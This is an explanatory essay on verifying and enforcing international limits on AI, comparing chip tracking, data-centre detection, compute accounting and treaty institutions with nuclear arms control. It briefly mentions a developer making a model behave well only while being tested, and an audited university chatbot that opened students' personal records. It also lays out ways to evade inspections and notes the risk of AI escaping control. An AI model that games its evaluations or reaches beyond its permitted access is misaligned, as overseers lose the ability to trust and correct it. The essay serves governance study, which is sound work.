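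The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended differently. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles.

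After several years of fruitless talks, *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* (Gray and Costlow, 2018) recommended that the United States leave the treaty, even though this risked an aggressive Russian reaction. The alternative was to go on negotiating while Russia kept the missile. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

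The US withdrawal was a restorative response, the kind Iklé thought would deter nobody. Russia had cheated for years, and the withdrawal left both sides free to build the missiles. Gray and Costlow still had a point, because staying in would have taught Russia that cheating had no consequences. The United States also had its own reason to leave, since China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of such missiles. Threatening to withdraw is a weak way to enforce a treaty that both parties now find inconvenient.

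New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia then refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance, and a month later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States again responded with reciprocal measures, including revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits.

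A simple model shows how an expiry date can weaken such a treaty. Let mutual restraint be worth $b$ a year to each side, let cheating bring a one-time gain $g$, and let discovery end the treaty for good. If each side values next year at a fraction $\delta$ of this one, and the treaty has $n$ years left to run after this one, then cheating does not pay as long as

$$g < b\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^n).$$

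With $b=10$, $g=30$ and $\delta=0.9$, the treaty must have at least four years left to deter cheating. In strict theory the problem is worse, because each side can foresee that the other will cheat near the end and so has a reason to cheat earlier. Governments usually avoid this because they expect a new treaty to follow the old one. That expectation had largely gone by 2023, when Russia was refusing talks because of Ukraine.

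Even so, neither side rushed to expand its arsenal. American officials judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024, which would have made little military difference. Adding warheads to missiles takes time and money, and each side expected the other to match it. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but he did not propose bringing back inspections.

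New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, and they had no new treaty ready to replace it. Each can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, but satellite images don't show how many warheads each missile carries. Under the treaty, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads.

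## What about AI could an inspector check?

An AI model is easier to inspect while it is being trained than once it is in use. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building full of cooling equipment and months of electricity. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to users. It has no parts that an inspector could count, as they could count a missile's warheads. Running the model takes far less equipment and electricity than training it, and copying it takes only a hard drive.

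| Stage | Visible from outside | Needs access | Leaves little trace | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, large sales and shipments | Serial numbers and exact counts | A few hundred smuggled chips | Uranium |
| Data centre | Large buildings, cooling, power lines | Which chips are inside | A site in a shipping container | Enrichment plant |
| Training run | Heavy use of electricity | What the chips are computing | A small run in a busy data centre | Enriching uranium for a bomb |
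| Stored weights | Nothing | Where the files are and who guards them | A copy on a drive | Stock of plutonium |
| Deployment | Products open to the public | Use inside a company or army | Use on one or two servers | A weapon in service |
| Copies | Weights that somebody publishes | Copies the owner admits to | All other copies | None |

### Chips

Only a few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and that three firms supply the fast memory. A registry could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working however few chips a violation takes, because inspectors would follow each one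 separately. They also think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. (They consider only whether tracking is technically possible, and leave aside whether governments and companies would allow it.)

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and international inspectors could check samples. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Smuggling makes tracing harder.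 The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024.

Many proposals treat chips as AI's counterpart to uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and found that several favoured controlling chips because software is hard to monitor. Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them.

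In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, while 10,000 H100 chips come in 1,250 servers that together weigh about 160 tonnes. (The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is the usual unit for AI computing power.) A hidden stock of chips also loses much of its value within several years as better ones appear, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

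### Data centres

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually find it. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Cooling equipment explains most of the difference, because a 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the rooftop equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

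Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre, unlike an office, uses nearly the same amount of power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and most presumably do nothing that a treaty would forbid. Inspectors could visit all of them, but not every building that draws 100 kilowatts, because there are millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

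These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions hiding a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power station. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a determined state could plausibly train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The secrecy would be expensive, because engineers have to repair such clusters constantly. Satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would be more likely to spot the construction and repairs than the finished site.

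Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their 10,000-chip boundary for unhidden sites comes only from Clymer's work, and intelligence agencies may detect more than they publish. Uranium enrichment is still easier to hide. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year may need only about 100 kilowatts, a hundredth of what a site with 10,000 H100s draws. A large training site today is much easier to find than the enrichment plants that inspectors missed in Iraq.

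### Training runs

From outside, an observer can tell that a data centre is busy but not what it is doing. Training a forbidden model and answering customers' questions can use the same chips in the same building. To tell which is happening, an inspector has to enter the data centre or get data from inside it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose to account for computing power much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. The owner declares what its chips did, and inspectors check the declaration and then look for time that it does not explain:

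$$\text{unexplained chip-hours} = \text{chips}\times\text{hours} - \text{chip-hours of verified work}.$$

Small errors matter here, as they do at a large plutonium plant. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days and inspectors can account for 95% of the work. The missing 5% equals 5,000 chips running for the whole period. At 40% of their top speed, which is fairly typical, those chips could perform about $1.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Inspectors could still be sure that nobody had broken a limit of $10^{26}$, but not a limit of $10^{25}$. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that lower ceiling as part of a "pause button" for AI.

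AI inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because they can repeat a computation. Developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training. An inspector can pick a stretch of training between two snapshots at random, rerun it from the first and check whether the result matches the second. If 1% of the declared stretches are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, and a developer could design false records to pass the test.

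Rerunning the work also requires the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Both sides would need a computing cluster that neither could use to steal or cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". A hardware feature called Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run an agreed test on encrypted data and release only the result, might help. The UK's AI Security Institute tried such a test with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing.

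A cruder method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers would fit through the slow connection, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. The limit would also hinder a violator who spread one training run over many sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, as long as inspectors knew about the sites.

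### Weights and copies

Under the START I treaty, some American and Russian inspectors stayed at the other side's missile plants around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. Guards at a data centre could check lorries for chips in the same way. But someone could still send a model's weights out over a cable or carry them out on a drive. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

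The nuclear comparison fails most completely for model weights. Plutonium accounting works because a plant that ships 5 kg has 5 kg less, but a company still has its original model after someone steals a copy, so its accounts would still balance. Hatz reports that even supporters of chip controls see no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, and that such a release could undermine those controls.

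The best available remedy is to prevent the weights from being taken out of the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest very strong security there and close monitoring of all activity inside. A limit on outgoing traffic would help. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take almost twelve days to send out, but the data centre could still send hundreds of pages of text every second. Large services would need a higher limit, which would let a thief take the weights out faster.

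An inspector can easily test a public product from outside, but those tests reveal nothing about a model that a company or army uses privately. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and make the model behave well during them. An inspector with access can do better by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the model that passed its safety tests.

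Hardly any of these checks work once a copy of a model is outside a monitored site. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each. Together they draw about 20 kilowatts, and satellites can reliably find only sites that draw about 500 times as much. Baker and colleagues leave such small-scale use largely outside their plan, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary people's computers.

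Anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it, so it matters how far these models trail the best closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Part of the apparent drop may come from the change in method. Benchmarks also don't measure danger directly. If the lag for a dangerous skill is close to three months, a government that discovers the skill in a new closed model has very little time before anybody can download a model with a similar skill.

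### How ready are the methods?

The table draws on the assessments by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues.

| Method | State of readiness | Secret it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain tracking | Governments already monitor some exports, but nobody runs a worldwide registry | How much computing power each company or army has, and where |
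| Satellites and power monitoring | Satellites work now for large sites; linking power use to training needs research | Locations, and power use at other sensitive sites |
| On-site inspection | Could begin at once with permission, but needs agreed standards | Hardware, security arrangements, customers |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Needs years of research and more secure chips | Models, training code, users' data |
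| Devices attached to the chips | Need research, but could suit existing chips | Models, training code, users' data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready now | Anything an employee knows |
| National intelligence | In use now | The agency's own sources and methods |

A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Delaying the reply could only make the chip seem further away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider the main weakness to be that anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different place. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was introducing software that would let data-centre owners keep track of their chips, but the software is optional, and somebody hiding chips from inspectors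 would not install it.

Chips could also detect forbidden work and report it. The closest precedent that Wasil and colleagues found is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But Nvidia accidentally released software in 2021 that removed this restriction from one model, and by 2022 miners had found a way round it on most cards. States trying to evade a treaty would have far more skill and money than the miners.

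Buyers may also fear the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. The regulator was worried about chips that can report their location and activity to an American company. Buyers might more easily accept separate devices that both sides have examined, such as power sensors or taps on network cables.

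Whistleblowers can expose a forbidden project without any new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, paid $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. If 200 people know about a forbidden project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 87%. With ten people, it is about 10%. But the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years, so people in a police state are evidently much less likely to talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to find a safe way to make contact.

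Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect's permission and can steal documents that no inspector would see. However, other governments cannot easily check an agency's claims, and the false American claims about Iraq gave them good reason to want to check.

### The fading threshold

Limits on training compute are attractive because inspectors can count chips and hours. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If a capability takes $C_0$ today and efficiency improves by a factor $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

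$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{r^{\,t}}.$$

Suppose a dangerous capability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today. The table shows how much compute it would take in three years, and how many H100s could do that computation in 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10^{26}$ FLOP | 29,000 | A site that satellites can find |
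| 1.8 times | $1.7\times10^{25}$ | 5,000 | Smaller than satellites reliably find |
| 3 times | $3.7\times10^{24}$ | 1,100 | A building with cooling like a hospital's |
| 6 times | $4.6\times10^{23}$ | 130 | Roughly a shipping container |

Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improves about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so sixfold is slightly above that range. The paper's data stop in 2023, before companies began to get large gains from additional training and from letting models reason for longer. The table also assumes that chips do not improve, and faster chips would shrink the site further.

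With threefold annual improvement, the run would need fewer than 10,000 H100s after about a year. A violator could stay below that number today by training for 300 days instead of 100. From the following year, a developer could also reach the same capability openly without exceeding a fixed limit of $10^{26}$.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. A lower limit would again cover models with the capability in question, but it would also cover many more harmless projects and much smaller sites. Proposed limits already differ by up to a factor of a thousand, with the outright bans listed by Koopmanschap and Barten starting anywhere from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, that range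 equals a little over six years of progress.

Governments could also try to slow research that makes training more efficient, but a ban would be hard to police because the results can fit in an email. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might try, and notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Governments could interview a few hundred experts. Interviews would lose much of their value if AI systems did the research, although those systems would still need chips to run on.

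Even a complete pause gets harder to enforce with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster the later it began. In the main example, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later.

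As this window shrinks, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would stay worthwhile for almost 32 months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they leave out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which could end an agreement sooner. The general point is still convincing, because more chips shorten the time to a breakout without speeding up a council's decision.

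Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back any particular capability indefinitely. They would use it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Which rules could governments check now?

Governments could start by banning very large training runs, for example those above $10^{27}$ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size takes about 290,000 H100s, which use as much electricity as a small city. Governments could find the sites by satellite, and inspectors allowed inside could count the chips, install cameras and ask the owner to account for how it used the chips. If the inspectors were still unsure, they could require the owner to switch off some of the chips, then monitor them to check that they stayed off.

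Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. His argument applies mainly to AI development on thousands of specialised chips. He wanted governments to develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and to set up an incomplete inspection system early so they could expand it quickly in a crisis.

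It will take longer before inspectors can verify a rule about how a company trains its model, such as a ban on certain biological data. They could question employees now, but checking the computation itself requires trusted clusters and secure devices that engineers have yet to build or test properly. Hidden sites would remain a problem even with those tools. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible violator chooses the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs in declared data centres and 30% of those in hidden ones, the violator would use a hidden centre and face a 30% chance of being caught.

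No inspector can reliably check how people use a model that they have already copied. This matters much more for small groups than for agreements between large states, which care most about who is training the next frontier model and have training sites that can be inspected. Small groups cannot afford a frontier training run today, so checks on training affect them only by limiting which models exist for them to steal or download. Once a group has the weights, the police have to look for whatever else it needs, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA, though a group planning a cyberattack may need nothing else.

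## Which institutions have been proposed for AI, and how would they enforce limits?

Many of the international bodies proposed for AI would have no power to enforce limits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds: a panel of experts to report on risks and opportunities, a partnership to bring advanced AI to poorer countries, a joint project for safety research, and an organisation to set safety standards. Only the standards organisation might check whether countries comply, and Ho and colleagues leave open how it would persuade countries to take part.

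Under the main proposals, a body that enforced limits on AI would get its power from the Security Council, access to markets, a treaty between the United States and China, ownership of the technology, the supply of chips, or the fear of sabotage.

| Proposal | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Who acts | If a great power refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International inspectors | The agency's board, then the Security Council | Member states | It vetoes any action |
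| Certified regulators | National regulators, with an international body checking them | The international body | Each member, through its own trade laws | It loses trade but keeps its home market |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | A council of the United States and China | Member states, with force as a last resort | It blocks the council, but its rival may act alone |
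| Joint project | Members' police and intelligence agencies | The members | Members, by banning all rival projects | It builds its own |
| Chip club | Members' regulators and export officials | The members | Members, by withholding chips | It makes its own chips |
| Threatened sabotage | Each power's spies | Each power for itself | The same power | There is nothing to refuse |

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

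In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect the project's systems, require audits and limit how the developer used those systems.

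*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the IAEA only refers violations to the Security Council. An AI agency would have the same weakness unless governments gave it powers they have never given the IAEA.

The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites inspectors may visit. An AI agency that copied the nuclear system faithfully would inspect almost every country except those that train most frontier models.

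If the great powers accepted inspectors, they would worry about what the inspectors learned. Trager and colleagues would rather have each country's own regulator deal with its companies, partly because governments with leading developers fear that an international body would spread their secrets. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", but add that the great powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems and that inspections might work between lesser rivals. They seem right about a shared interest in preventing accidents, since no government wants an AI system that escapes its control, but the argument is less convincing for a government that thinks it can build the system safely and win a war with it.

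### Certified regulators and closed markets

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work much like ICAO's audits of aviation regulators, with a penalty attached:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country's regulator applies them to its own companies.
3. The organisation checks the regulator and certifies the country, or refuses to.
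4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop selling them AI chips.

In the stronger version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. This addresses the free-rider problem with ordinary sanctions, where a government can keep trading with the violator by doing nothing. Under this scheme, customs officers enforce the ban automatically. A government that wanted to help the violator would have to change its law, and it could then lose its own certificate.

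Something similar already works for aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

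Large countries are harder to move. Suppose a country sells 100 units of AI products a year and gains 30 from having lax rules. If it sells a share $h$ at home, and certified countries buy a share $m$ of its exports, losing its certificate means losing sales of

$$100\,(1-h)\,m.$$

A small exporter that sells 10% at home loses 45 if certified countries buy half of its exports, so it does better to tighten its rules. If they buy only a quarter, it loses 22.5 and does better to keep them lax. A large country that sells 75% at home loses at most 25, even if every foreign buyer is certified. (Withholding chips would add to the loss, but a large country is also the most likely to make its own.)

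Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and use trade bans to draw in the rest. On these numbers, that would depend on the founders being large customers. A powerful offender may also escape the full penalty. The money-laundering body suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but it decides by consensus, and for years afterwards Ukraine asked it without success to blacklist Russia.

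The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence agencies, so a government could put its most dangerous project in a military laboratory and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, that the serious risks will probably appear there first, and that arms control will be slower. Rules for companies could also be used to test ideas for military ones. These are good reasons to start with companies, but the exemption becomes more attractive as the civilian rules get stricter.

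Customs officers might also struggle to apply the ban. Companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, and none of this is visible in the finished goods. A ban on AI services and chips would be easier to enforce than a ban on every product made with AI's help, though it would also do less harm to its target.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, have written a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its rules would depend on how much compute a training run uses.

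| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

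Some companies have already trained models with more compute than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about three times the limit to train its V3 model in 2024. MIRI's researchers chose a low figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models under supervision. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. MIRI's researchers concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they fear that home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

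An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The deadlines are much shorter than those in nuclear safeguards. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. The council can call for sanctions against a violator, demand that it give up its chips, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizures and air strikes.

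The draft describes protective actions as a last resort. Outside emergencies, governments should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. A country that attacks must publicly explain its purpose and its targets, and must stop once the danger has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. However, a member needs no permission to attack, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself.

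A country may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first remove or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, the remaining members may still attack it. These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left without giving up its reactor. They also give the right to withdraw little practical value, which a parliament suspicious of the treaty would notice before ratifying it.

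Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a less military case for a ban in Persuasion in mid-2026. He wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence because he thinks its builders could not control it. Under his plan, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement to do the same. Members would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti argues that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This is weak support for a ban on building superintelligence, because several countries built nuclear weapons during that time and chose not to use them.

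The AI auditor Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, objects that no company or country can risk stopping first. She would instead make developers register frontier models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their products. In one audit, she found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records and that the engineers had fixed the problem without officially recording it.

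MIRI's researchers accept part of August's objection. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their treaty would therefore bind both countries, so neither would have to stop first. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign it today and propose starting with smaller measures to build confidence. August's rules could be among those measures, but they do not limit what anyone may train.

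Under the treaty, a violator with thousands of chips could start a forbidden run quickly, which some people might consider too lenient. MIRI's researchers say that if governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers prefer to keep the chips for useful work and rely on monitoring, which would give other countries months rather than years to respond to a breakout.

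### One project instead of many

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, should be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) Member countries would ban everyone else from developing it and share the benefits of the consortium's work. This arrangement, like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, would make violations easier to recognise.

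The consortium's members, not the consortium itself, would have to enforce its monopoly by finding and closing rival projects. The proposal deliberately does not cover how they would do this or why they would agree to it. Until somebody fills this gap, the plan can work only with one of the other five.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is one of two existing organisations that often serve as models. It shows that governments can fund expensive research together. But its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a laboratory with the world's most dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret. CERN also has no power over physicists who work elsewhere. Ho and colleagues use it as a model only for joint safety research. They worry that companies might not give such a project enough access to their AI models, or that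 it would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to what a joint AI project would need. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommended it as a model in 2025. The United States had the best technology and began with about 61% of the votes, while other countries joined because they wanted the service. Governments could set it up quickly because they left the permanent terms for later. The Soviet Union stayed out, however, and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The second satellite network did no great harm, but a second project to build superintelligence would bring back the race that the consortium was supposed to end.

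MIRI's researchers object to anyone building superintelligence soon, including an international laboratory, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue human goals. They would accept a cautious, globally monitored project later, as one condition for lifting their proposed ban. Putting the ban before the project answers their objection, but it also means that the project could not provide the power to enforce the ban.

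### Chips in return for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024. The United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply chain, would make three linked promises: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits with other members, and to prevent countries outside the group from undercutting them. Only countries that accepted the rules could get chips and AI services.

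The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. A good objection is that sharing civilian technology can help countries build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller disputed the wider link between nuclear power and weapons in 2017, arguing that countries with nuclear power programmes had rarely gone on to build weapons, partly because outsiders watched them more closely and they had more to lose from sanctions.

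Chips may be a better bargaining tool than reactors because buyers need new ones every few years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that continued, a country that could buy no more chips would fall behind by a factor of at least 16 in two years. Suppliers could also keep some control after the sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "offline licensing" among the ways to enforce a compute limit. A chip that needed a new licence every month would stop working within a month of a breach. They compare this kind of prevention to an employer withholding tax from wages, rather than the government chasing unpaid tax later. MIRI's researchers mention a more drastic option in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's declared chips.

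The club has little power over a country that can make its own chips. China already makes some capable ones, and denying it better ones guarantees its chipmakers customers at home. The club might therefore work quite well on medium-sized countries for a long time, but on China only while its chip factories lag behind. A cautious buyer would also worry that a supplier might use a remote switch for other purposes.

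### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no institution. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position.

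Rivals would begin with spying. They could then quietly spoil a training run with cyberattacks, attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. MIRI's draft treaty would gather chips in declared sites, and one of its stated reasons is that other countries could then disable them more easily.

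Whether a state would really attack depends on what it believes about AI. Suppose that a finished model would give its owner a decisive advantage with probability $q$, which would cost the rival $D$. An attack succeeds in preventing this with probability $s$ and starts a war with probability $w$, which would cost the rival $W$. Attacking is then the better choice only if

$$s\,q\,D > w\,W.$$

With $D$ and $W$ both at 100 and an attack that works half the time, a government that puts $q$ at 20% should attack only if the chance of war is below 10%. If it puts $q$ at 60%, that limit rises to 30%. The threat is therefore most believable when both governments think superintelligence is close, which is also when each has the most reason to hide its work and hurry.

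Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem. Spies may miss a breakthrough that needs no new building, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance and prompt a needless attack. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a country retaliates after an attack that nobody can overlook. A country that sabotages an AI project has to act beforehand, based on an estimate of what a half-trained model will be able to do.

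Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. An imperfect threat may still be better than an unrestricted race or a treaty that nobody will sign. It may also persuade governments to accept inspections, because a country can avoid an attack by showing its rivals that it is not doing what they fear. But the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants ended inspections at the most important sites, so sabotage can also cut off the information that would make another attack unnecessary.

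### An undeclared data centre with four months to go

Suppose an intelligence agency finds an undeclared data centre training a model beyond the agreed limit. The training run will finish in 120 days. The country responsible is medium-sized, has no veto anywhere and no nuclear weapons, and has joined whichever arrangement is in force.

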